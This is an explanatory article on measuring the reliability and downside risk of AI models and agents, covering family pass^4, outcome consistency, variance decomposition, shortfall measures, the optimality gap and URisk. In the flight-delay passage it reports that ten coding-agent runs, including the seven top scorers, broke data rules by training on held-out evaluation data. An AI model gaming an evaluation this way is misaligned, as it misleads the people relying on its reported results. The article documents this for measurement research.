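*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind published in November 2026, combines repeated attempts with changed questions. It contains 544 short text and image prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code and collected six answers per prompt.

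The main score is family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. Under family pass@4, it gets credit if it solves the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

| Model or group | Correct on a single attempt | Family pass^4 |
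|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (highest family pass^4) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Five leading models | 96% to 98% | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |
| Lowest of the 18 models | not given here | 18.6% |

The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points, but it adds little information beyond family pass^4 because family pass@4 is close to 100% for nearly every model. The five leading models all reach 100%, so their gap is 100 minus their family pass^4.

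Some of the drop from 98% to 92% occurs because all sixteen answers in a family must be right. If Astra's errors were scattered at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get all sixteen right in only 70% of families. Astra did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be clustered. A family contains 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 wrong answers on average, and 7.6% of families contain at least one, so a family that fails has about 4.6 wrong answers on average. If the errors were scattered at random, it would have about 1.2.

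If the model gets one variant wrong every time, it gives four wrong answers out of sixteen. Astra's failures therefore look much more like one bad variant in a family than an occasional slip, although failing each of the four variants about a quarter of the time would give the same average. This matters to users because asking again helps with a slip but not with a variant that always fails.

Grouped by subject, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Faisal attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths in images, and 23% to miscounted objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on images than on text. Averaging over families also gives subjects weights that were not derived from use. There are 13 families on following constraints and 2 on cause and effect, so following constraints counts more than six times as much.

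Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so these scores aren't failure rates for everyday questions. In Zhao's terms, the exam is a test for discovering faults. Because the older models' errors determined which questions went in, some progress was likely in any case, which complicates the claim in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

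Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam, according to Faisal, so Astra has an average surplus of 7 points over the human baseline. That baseline can't be used for family pass^4, which requires sixteen correct answers, because a person who had to answer all sixteen correctly would presumably also score lower than 90.8%.

### Agents that become more capable

Measures such as pass^k mix how often an agent succeeds with how predictable it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton researchers, tries to separate the two. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The airline set originally had 50 tasks,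 but other researchers had found errors in 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and one that it solves half the time contributes 0. In the long run, system E would score 0.36 and system F would score 1, as would an agent that fails everything. With only five attempts, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. The published conference version is the one to quote because it corrects a mistake that readers found in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency.

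For robustness, the researchers changed the conditions in three ways. They reworded the instructions, altered the format of the tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Each robustness score is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

The ceiling is meant to stop gains from counting, but it is applied after averaging, so gains on some tasks can still offset losses on others. An agent that fails a quarter of the tasks it used to solve but solves as many new ones still scores a perfect 1. Similarly, an update can break correct answers without lowering the average. Comparing results task by task would catch this, but it requires several attempts at each task under both conditions. With one attempt each, system E would appear to lose 16% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.2) even if nothing had changed.

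Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while the overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models were noticeably better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules.

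Outcome consistency stayed low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to approach a task. A simpler explanation is that a weak model fails many tasks on every attempt, and the formula counts each of those tasks as perfectly consistent. As a model improves, a task may go from never solved to solved half the time, which helps anyone who can check the answer but lowers consistency on that task from 1 to 0. Pass^k would rise in that case, so the slow progress in reliability can't be read as slow progress in pass^k.

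Faghih and colleagues found a clearer decline in dependability when they switched on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of only 3.0 points, but the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Across wordings, 25% of the questions became easier to get right and 32% became harder.

The overall reliability score in the Princeton study is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent with scores of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.9 gets 0.77, a respectable score that could mislead someone who needs consistency above all. The researchers therefore advise looking at the separate measures. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine.

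## Variance across tasks, runs and conditions

When a report says how much a system's results vary, it usually gives a standard deviation after a plus-or-minus sign. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which for a score table is:

variance = average over all cells of (difference − mean difference)²

System B has eight cells 4 points below its mean of +4 and two cells 16 points above it. Its variance is therefore (8 × 4² + 2 × 16²) / 10 = 64, and its standard deviation is 8. Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of cells to estimate the variance of a larger population from a sample, which would give a standard deviation of 8.4 here.

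### Gains and losses count alike

| System | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Shortfall frequency | Mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 20% | 2.4 |
| D | 4 | 9.8 | 60% | 2.4 |

B and C are mirror images around their mean, so both would appear in a report as "4 ± 8", even though only C ever falls below the baseline.

The opposite error is to treat variance as failure when there is none. B looks riskier than A because its scores vary more, but neither has a shortfall. An improvement can also increase variance. If A gained 20 points in one cell and stayed the same elsewhere, its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 6.

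Both errors can occur with real systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that trains a model to predict flight delays, and asked them to improve it. They tested six pairings of agent software and language model, with 52 runs each, and scored the resulting models by AUC on a million flights from 2006 that the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. Excluding these ten runs lowered the median standard deviation within a pairing from 0.0133 to 0.0107. Legitimate scores that high would have raised the standard deviation just as much.

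Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the same programs on flights from 2007. The median standard deviation fell from 0.0107 to 0.0060, but with the original program as the baseline, the number of rule-abiding runs that fell short rose from 0 to 33 out of 446 (a total that includes runs with a larger model). The average gain over the baseline had shrunk from 0.0280 to 0.0092, which left much less room for a bad run. The standard deviation alone would therefore have made the agents' work look safer after the shift.

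### What the plus or minus refers to

A table with several runs per cell has several sources of variation, and a standard deviation can describe any of them. Suppose again that each of B's scores is the average of two runs, one 10 points above it and one 10 points below. The variance of all twenty runs then splits into four parts.

| Source of variation in B | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation |
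|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Task averages are 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 24 | 4.9 |
| Conditions | Condition averages are 8 and 0 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Combinations of task and condition | The rest of the 64 between cells | 24 | 4.9 |
| Runs within a cell | 10² | 100 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 164 | 12.8 |

The third part, which statisticians call an interaction, arises because B does well on tasks 4 and 5 only in familiar conditions. A report could correctly give B's result as 4 ± 4, 4 ± 8, 4 ± 10 or 4 ± 12.8. It could also give 4 ± 3.2, where 3.2 is the standard deviation of the whole table's average between rounds of runs if the runs were independent (√(100 / 10) ≈ 3.2).

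Splitting the variance shows where the variation comes from. In D, for example, tasks account for 56 of the 96, so a buyer would mainly want to know which tasks D does badly. The split doesn't distinguish B from C, because C's cells have the same three parts as B's (24, 16 and 24).

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that reported noise is uninterpretable unless the report specifies which kind it is. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on planning and optimisation problems, does this well by labelling its error bars as sample standard deviations over three runs and stating that they aren't confidence intervals, which would describe the uncertainty of an estimate.

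With only one run per cell, testers can't separate variation between runs from the interaction, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses only one run per cell. It adds typos, stray spaces, rewordings and other changes that keep the meaning to questions from established benchmarks, then divides the variance in correctness between the questions and their altered versions. The altered versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are upper bounds on the effect of the alterations, since some answers would have changed on a second attempt at the same wording.

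The grader can add variation too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, uses a language model to judge success. Three complete reruns gave standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Rerunning only the judge on saved records of the agents' work gave 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. These estimates are rough because they come from only three repeats, but they suggest that a good part of the agents' apparent inconsistency came from the judge.

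More data reduces only some of these parts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings or repeats reduces the variation from each. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a choice that stays fixed throughout the test, such as the scoring method, so testers have to try other choices and report how the results change.

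### Constant failure and pass-or-fail scores

A system that scores 40 points below the baseline in every cell has a variance of zero, like system A, because variance measures only how much results differ from one another. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists two defining properties of a measure of variability: it is zero for any constant, and it stays the same when every result moves by the same amount. If all of B's scores dropped by 100 points, its standard deviation would still be 8, but its mean shortfall would rise from 0 to 96.

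*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On one expense-reimbursement task, the model Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Doubao has no variance on this task because it did equally badly every time.

For pass-or-fail results, the success rate determines the total variance, so reporting both adds no information. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a system that succeeds with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. It is 0.09 both for a system that succeeds 90% of the time and for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

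The split is still informative because it can differ between systems with the same total variance. Systems E and F from the pass^k example both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of E's variance comes from runs, because it succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while all of F's comes from tasks, because it always solves the same 80% of them.

### Failures that occur together

Unlike the mean shortfall, variance depends on whether failures coincide. Suppose a system fails each of ten tasks 10% of the time, scoring 0 for a failure and 1 for a success. If the failures are independent, the average score over the ten tasks has a variance of 0.09 / 10 = 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the system always fails either all ten or none, the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With a baseline of 1 on every task, the mean shortfall over many rounds is 0.1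 in both cases.

For n tasks with the same success rate p and the same correlation ρ between any two of them:

variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Even a small correlation between tasks limits how much adding tasks can reduce the variance of the average. If ρ is 0.1 here, the variance stays above 0.009 however many tasks the testers add, so a thousand correlated tasks give a less precise estimate of the average than ten independent ones.

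The mean shortfalls are equal only if the testers measure the shortfall on each task separately. Suppose they instead average the ten scores and require an average of at least 0.85. If failures are independent, the system misses this requirement in 26% of rounds, usually by a little, and the mean shortfall is 0.022. If failures coincide, it misses in only 10% of rounds, but by the full 0.85 each time, so the mean shortfall is 0.085.

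Whether correlated failures are worse than independent ones depends on how the tasks are connected. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they are independent, at least one fails in 9.75% of cases and both fail in 0.25%. With a correlation measured in the study, these figures are 8.3% and 1.7%. The expected number of failed steps is 0.1 in both cases. Correlation therefore makes the job less likely to fail when both steps must succeed, but more likely to fail when the second step is a backup for the first.

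*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that serve as backups for one another, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

Agents that share a model can fail on nearly all the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed, and their failures had a correlation of 0.92. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference.

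*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests modelling such links with copulas, which are functions that join several separate distributions into one. Copulas require an assumption about how failures depend on each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if this assumption is wrong, more data can make the result worse, because the range of estimates narrows around an incorrect value and eventually excludes the true one.

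### A hundred trainings of the same algorithm

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and two training runs with identical settings can turn out very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task, changing only the random seed, and measured each run's performance as its average reward over all of its training.

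Only about 32% of the resulting distributions showed no significant departure from a normal distribution. Others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed with scores near zero, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean excluded those scores.

In a simplified example where 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. A chart showing one standard deviation on either side of the mean would have a band from 193 to 927, which excludes every failed run and extends well above the best score.

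Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, as a percentage of the range of scores on the task. This would capture the failed pendulum runs, but like other measures of spread, it is also small when an algorithm fails on nearly every run. When they compared four algorithms on 48 of the tasks, they left 27 out of the main comparison because at least one algorithm did so badly there that its spread was misleadingly small. On the other 21 tasks, the spread averaged 12% for TD-MPC, 18% for TD-MPC2, 20% for SAC and 29% for PPO. TD-MPC's low spread does not show that it is dependable, because on 17 of the 48 tasks even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

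They also trained two older algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, 100 times each on five Atari games. The average spreads were similar, at 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. But Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs averaged 49% of the scale, while DQN's 95th-percentile runs averaged 28%, so a bad run of Rainbow generally beat a good run of DQN.

### What repeating a coding test achieves

Repeated running is much cheaper when each run is a single answer instead of a whole training. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They used two prompts and five runs of each problem per prompt, for 15,840 judged answers, and asked how much the repeats improved the precision of the average score. With N problems and R runs of each:

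variance of the average score = (problem variance + run variance / R) / N

The problem variance measures how much the chance of success, p, differs between problems. The run variance is the average of p(1 − p) across problems. Adding problems reduces the effect of both variances, while repeating runs on the same problems reduces only the effect of the run variance.

Gemini 3 Flash would benefit most from repeated runs, with a variance of 0.090 between problems and 0.064 between runs of the same problem. The standard deviation of its average score is 3.9 points with one run per problem, 3.2 with five, and 3.0 with infinitely many. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, unlimited runs would reduce this standard deviation by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs, so there was little variation to average out.

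These figures apply to a reader who wants to know how a model would do on new problems of the same kind. If only these 99 problems matter, the variance between problems can be left out, and the standard deviation for Gemini 3 Flash with five runs is 1.1 points. Treating all 495 answers as independent gives 1.8 points, which is wrong for both purposes. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for variation between problems, they couldn't distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard.

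They advise running each problem two or three times to estimate the two variances, then using the remaining runs for new problems. This advice depends on the temperature they used, which was 0.3 for most models and makes answers fairly predictable. Repeats would help more at the higher temperatures that many tests use.

Wang, by contrast, found that averaging over repeated answers can greatly improve precision. The two findings are compatible because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much uncertainty as the variation in answers. Testers who use another model's results as the baseline are making this kind of comparison, so repeats help them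 more than they would expect from Zhou and colleagues' figures.

### When variance is enough

If the differences from the baseline follow a normal distribution, their mean m and standard deviation s determine both of the basic downside figures:

shortfall frequency = Φ(−m/s)

mean shortfall = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function used in GeoRisk, and φ is the height of the bell curve. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8, the formulas give a shortfall frequency of 31% and a mean shortfall of 1.6. Neither B (0% and 0) nor C (20% and 2.4) is close to these values, because their differences are far from normally distributed.

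The formulas predict shortfalls much better on the flight-delay programs. On the 2007 flights, a mean gain of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0060 imply that about 6% of runs fall below the baseline, and 7.4% did. On the 2006 flights, the formulas predict about two shortfalls in 446 runs, and there were none. A reader with both the mean and the standard deviation would have expected the shortfalls, but the standard deviation alone would have misled them.

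A normal distribution is most plausible when each result is an average over many tasks that don't all fail together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs on 500 programming tasks for each of 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. The run averages passed a normality test in 11 of the 12 combinations. Ten runs can reveal only large departures from normality, so the better reason to expect a normal distribution is that each average covers 500 results. Tanaka and Mahmood looked at single tasks, so their results weren't averaged across tasks.

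Variance is also what testers need for deciding how many times to repeat a test. A common approximation for the number of runs per system is:

runs = 16 × (standard deviation / smallest gap worth detecting)²

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level takes 9 runs of each agent, and a gap of 1 point takes 36. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's six pairings, the largest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, which they calculate would take about 66 runs of each agent to detect.

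Testers who want to estimate a mean shortfall should base such a plan on the variance of the shortfalls, not the variance of the scores. C and D have the same mean shortfall, but the variance of the shortfalls is 23.0 for C and 3.8 for D. If the testers drew cells at random from a larger set with the same pattern of results, they would need six times as many cells for C as for D to estimate the mean shortfall with the same precision.

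## Measures that count only shortfalls

System C fails rarely but badly, system D fails often but slightly, and the mean shortfall is 2.4 for both. To tell such systems apart, testers can raise each shortfall to a power before averaging. This gives the lower partial moments mentioned earlier:

lower partial moment of order k = average over all cells of max(0, baseline − score)^k

At order 0, every shortfall counts as 1 whatever its size, and a cell without one counts as 0, so this average is the shortfall frequency. At order 1, it is the mean shortfall, and at order 2, it is the mean squared shortfall.

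| System | Order 0 (frequency) | Order 1 (mean shortfall) | Order 2 (mean squared shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.4 | 28.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

By frequency, D is three times as bad as C. By mean squared shortfall, C is three times as bad as D. At order k, C's value divided by D's is:

(0.2 × 12^k) / (0.6 × 4^k) = 3^(k − 1)

This ratio equals 1 only when k is 1, so the mean shortfall is the only measure in the family that gives these two systems the same value.

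Choosing an order means deciding how harm grows with the size of a shortfall. Order 0 fits if a regulator withdraws approval from any system that misses a requirement, because the size of the miss doesn't matter. In the dose-checking example, a shortfall of 12 points means 12 more wrong doses in every hundred, so order 1 fits if each wrong dose does about the same harm. Order 2 fits better if a pharmacist can catch a few extra errors but can't keep up with many. Order 2 gives one shortfall of 12 points the same weight as nine shortfalls of 4 points.

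Frequency and mean shortfall together still leave something out. If C's two failures were of 4 and 20 points instead of 12 each, both figures would stay the same, but the mean squared shortfall would rise from 28.8 to 41.6. The reason is that squaring also picks up how much the failures differ in depth:

mean squared shortfall = frequency × (average depth² + variance of depth)

The average and variance here cover only the failing cells, which gives 0.2 × (144 + 64) = 41.6.

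Squaring also magnifies the effects of rescaling. If the two reference scores for a task are half as far apart, its rescaled shortfalls double and its squared shortfalls quadruple. On pass-or-fail tasks with a baseline of 1 and one attempt per cell, every shortfall is 0 or 1, so lower partial moments of every order equal the failure rate.

### Below the baseline or below the mean

The mean squared shortfall is in squared points, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the semideviation below the baseline, is in ordinary points. Researchers also use a semideviation that replaces the baseline with the system's own mean score in the table. The two can differ widely, because a system with the same score on every task has a semideviation of zero below its own mean, even if that score is far below the baseline.

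| System | Semideviation below the baseline | Semideviation below its own mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3.6 |
| C | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| D | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 10 points too low in every cell | 10 | 0 |

A system that scores 10 points below the baseline everywhere never falls below its own mean, so the below-mean version gives it zero, the best possible score. B gets 3.6 even though it never falls below the baseline, because its two high scores raise its mean above the other eight. The below-mean version does distinguish B from C, unlike the standard deviation.

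Like the standard deviation, the below-mean semideviation can increase when a system improves. If A gained 20 points in one cell, its semideviation would rise from 0 to 1.9. Luo and colleagues point out that most practical measures of variability have this defect, called a lack of monotonicity. The semideviation below a fixed baseline doesn't have it, because raising a score can never increase a shortfall.

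A reader can't tell from the name alone which version a paper uses. Cesarone and colleagues call the below-mean version "semivolatility" and reserve "semideviation" for distances below a chosen target, but they use one abbreviation for both when labeling their investment strategies. Their target can be a fixed number or a market index that changes daily, much as a baseline can vary from cell to cell.

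The divisor for the sum of squares also varies. Luo and colleagues divide by the number of all results, as the table above does, but note that some authors divide only by the number of results below the reference point. For distances below the baseline, the second method would give C a semideviation of 12 instead of 5.4, and D one of 4 instead of 3.1. A system that fell 12 points short in a single cell out of a thousand would also get 12.

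### Human level on Atari

Reinforcement learning researchers report the mean shortfall under another name. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the optimality gap in 2021 as an alternative to the mean score, which a few games with enormous scores can dominate. On Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, it is:

optimality gap = average over all runs of max(0, 1 − score)

Counting only shortfalls reflects the view that once an agent plays as well as a person, further improvement matters little. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which proposes an inexpensive real-world benchmark for reinforcement learning, gives an example in which a score of 0.2 has a gap of 0.8.

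That benchmark can also use the best human score as the reference instead of the average. If random play scores 0 points in a game, an average person 100 and the best person 400, an agent that scores 100 has no gap relative to the average person and a gap of 0.75 relative to the best. Reports should therefore explain what "human level" means, as they would for any other human baseline.

### The performance profile

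The optimality gap is an area on a graph called a performance profile, which shows, for every possible score, the share of an algorithm's runs that scored higher. If four runs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, for example, the share at a score of 0.6 is half.

| Threshold | Share of runs above it | Share not above it | Width × share not above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
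| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 |

The last column adds up to 0.35, which is the area above the curve and to the left of human level. Averaging the four shortfalls gives the same answer, (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.35, because each run's shortfall is the length of the range of thresholds up to 1 that it failed to beat. The whole area under the curve is the mean score, 1.15. Nearly half of that area lies to the right of human level, all of it from the run that scored 3.0.

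The profiles for C and D are rectangles with equal areas because their mean shortfalls are equal. C's rectangle is 12 points wide and 0.2 high, and D's is 4 points wide and 0.6 high. The frequency depends only on the rectangle's height at the baseline, while the mean squared shortfall gives more weight to area further from the baseline.

If one system's profile is at least as high as another's at every threshold below the baseline, it does at least as well on lower partial moments of every order, so testers don't have to choose an order. C's and D's profiles cross, so which system does better depends on the order. Agarwal and colleagues write that on benchmarks with many tasks, one algorithm's profile is rarely above another's at every threshold.

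They recommend building the profile from individual runs rather than each game's average. An extreme run can then move the curve by no more than its own share of the runs, and good runs can't offset bad ones on the same game. For readers with no particular threshold in mind, they suggest plotting the optimality gap divided by the threshold across a range of thresholds.

When no system can beat the baseline, the gap adds nothing to the mean. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, Agarwal and colleagues divided all scores by the maximum of 1,000, so the gap was always 1 minus the mean. On the Procgen games, rescaling between the minimum and maximum scores had the same effect. They also measured Procgen scores relative to the older algorithm PPO. Every algorithm they compared did better than PPO, and the gaps were small.

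### Gains on average, losses below human level

Agarwal and colleagues applied these measures to algorithms trained on 200 million frames of each of 55 Atari games. The ranking by optimality gap differed from the rankings by median score and by interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all runs). The researchers concluded that newer algorithms had typically gained relative to humans on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

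Two of the algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, show how this can happen. IQN appeared better at thresholds of at least twice human level, and Rainbow at every lower threshold. Rainbow would therefore have the smaller gap for any baseline up to twice human level, even though IQN had more very high scores. The evidence is limited, since most of the algorithms had five runs per game. It is also old, since the algorithms date from 2015 to 2020.

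A similar pattern later appeared among agents that learn a model of the game and get only a few hours of play. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) splits the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark into two equal groups, one favouring agents and the other favouring humans. The agent with the best overall mean score had the worst score on the games that favour humans. Its scores on the two groups differed by a factor of 21. Some difference was inevitable because the groups reflect how agents compare with humans, so the agent's last place is stronger evidence than the size of the gap.

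The pattern has exceptions. Lim and colleagues' agent, JEDI, led on the human-favouring games and stayed competitive on the full set. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten games where progress had been slow because rewards are hard to find or come long after the actions that earn them. Wayfarer set a new best result on these games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Its largest gains were in games that need long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

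Researchers still use the optimality gap and performance profiles. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports both, with confidence intervals for the gap. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), a new training method, OPR, has the lowest gap on 49 Atari games, as well as the highest median and the largest share of games above human level. Yet OPR outscored one older method, SIL, on only 26 of the 49 games, about as many as expected by chance. Large improvements on a few games with very low scores can shrink the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't imply higher scores on most games.

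The interquartile mean is now a common headline figure, but it is a bad choice for studying failures. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it to compare three agents on 26 games with five runs each. This discards the lowest and highest quarters of each agent's 130 runs, so an agent could fail completely in more than thirty of them without affecting its score. In the invented example, the middle half of C's scores are all 8 and B's are all 0, so C would rank first of the four systems and B, which never fails, would rank last. The paper also plots a performance profile, which includes every run.

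### URisk

The optimality gap leaves gains above the baseline out entirely. Search engine researchers wanted a measure that would reward gains as well but penalise losses more heavily. Search engines rewrite queries and reorder results to improve quality on average, and each of these steps can make the results for some queries worse. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, describe a task that scored systems on this trade-off with the measure URisk:

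URisk = [sum of gains − (1 + α) × sum of losses] / number of queries

A gain or loss is the distance above or below the baseline's score on the same query. The parameter α sets the extra weight on losses. At α = 0, URisk is the ordinary mean difference, and at α = 5, a loss counts six times as much as a gain of the same size. Collins-Thompson and colleagues print the formula with losses defined as negative numbers, so, taken literally, losses would raise the score. The formula here uses positive amounts for losses, which gives the intended measure.

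Because the mean difference is the mean gain minus the mean shortfall, the formula simplifies:

URisk = mean gain − (1 + α) × mean shortfall = mean difference − α × mean shortfall

For C and D, this is 4 − 2.4α. They tie at every α, because raising α adds the same weight to every point of loss, so a deep failure still counts the same as several shallow ones with the same total. A and B also tie, at 4.

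URisk falls in a straight line as α rises, so anyone reading old results can use its values at two settings of α to recover the mean shortfall and every other value. NIST's *Web Track results* give four URisk values for udelManExp, a 2013 submission from the University of Delaware. These values are based on ERR-IA@20, a version of ERR@20 for queries that may have several meanings.

| α | URisk predicted from the first two values | URisk as published |
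|---|---|---|
| 0 | (used for the prediction) | 0.1661 |
| 1 | (used for the prediction) | 0.1322 |
| 5 | 0.1661 − 5 × 0.0339 = −0.0034 | −0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.1661 − 10 × 0.0339 = −0.1729 | −0.1733 |

The mean shortfall is 0.1661 − 0.1322 = 0.0339, and the mean gain is 0.1661 + 0.0339 = 0.2000. The small discrepancies at α = 5 and 10 come from rounding. The submission's gains were 5.9 times its losses, so its URisk turns negative once losses count more than 5.9 times as much as gains. The mean gain and mean shortfall alone would have given readers the same information as all four columns and been easier to understand.

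The Delaware team had done nothing special to limit losses. A team from the University of Waterloo had tuned its submission, UWCWEB13RISK01, for a risk-sensitive measure at α = 1. NIST's *Web Track results* give that submission −0.0559 at α = 0 and −0.1965 at α = 1. The difference, 0.1406, is its mean shortfall, about four times Delaware's. Those scores use a different measure from NDCG, which Waterloo had tuned for, but on NDCG@20 its mean shortfall was still larger, at 0.0608 against Delaware's 0.0252. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people helped to produce the Delaware results and the Waterloo system ran automatically. Still, it shows that tuning a system for a downside measure doesn't guarantee small losses on new queries.

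In the 2012 results described earlier, srchvrs12c09 overtook uogTrA44xi when losses counted eleven times as much as gains, but a much smaller weight also reverses their order. In *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis calculated URisk at several values of α for eight leading submissions, again with an Indri baseline. At α = 0, uogTrA44xi led srchvrs12c09 by 0.1185 to 0.1102. At α = 1, it trailed by 0.0556 to 0.0679, because its mean shortfall was 0.0629 and that of srchvrs12c09 was 0.0423. The two scores are equal at about α = 0.4, so a user who counts losses at least one and a half times as heavily as gains should prefer srchvrs12c09.

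### TRisk and the paired t test

A URisk of −0.05 might reflect a real weakness or an unlucky choice of queries. Dinçer and colleagues proposed TRisk to help readers judge which is more likely:

TRisk = URisk / standard error of URisk

TRisk is URisk divided by its standard error. To get URisk, testers multiply every loss by 1 + α, leave the gains unchanged, and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of these adjusted differences divided by the square root of the number of queries. When α = 0, TRisk equals the statistic of the paired t test, the usual test of whether two systems' averages differ on the same queries. With 50 queries, values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level.

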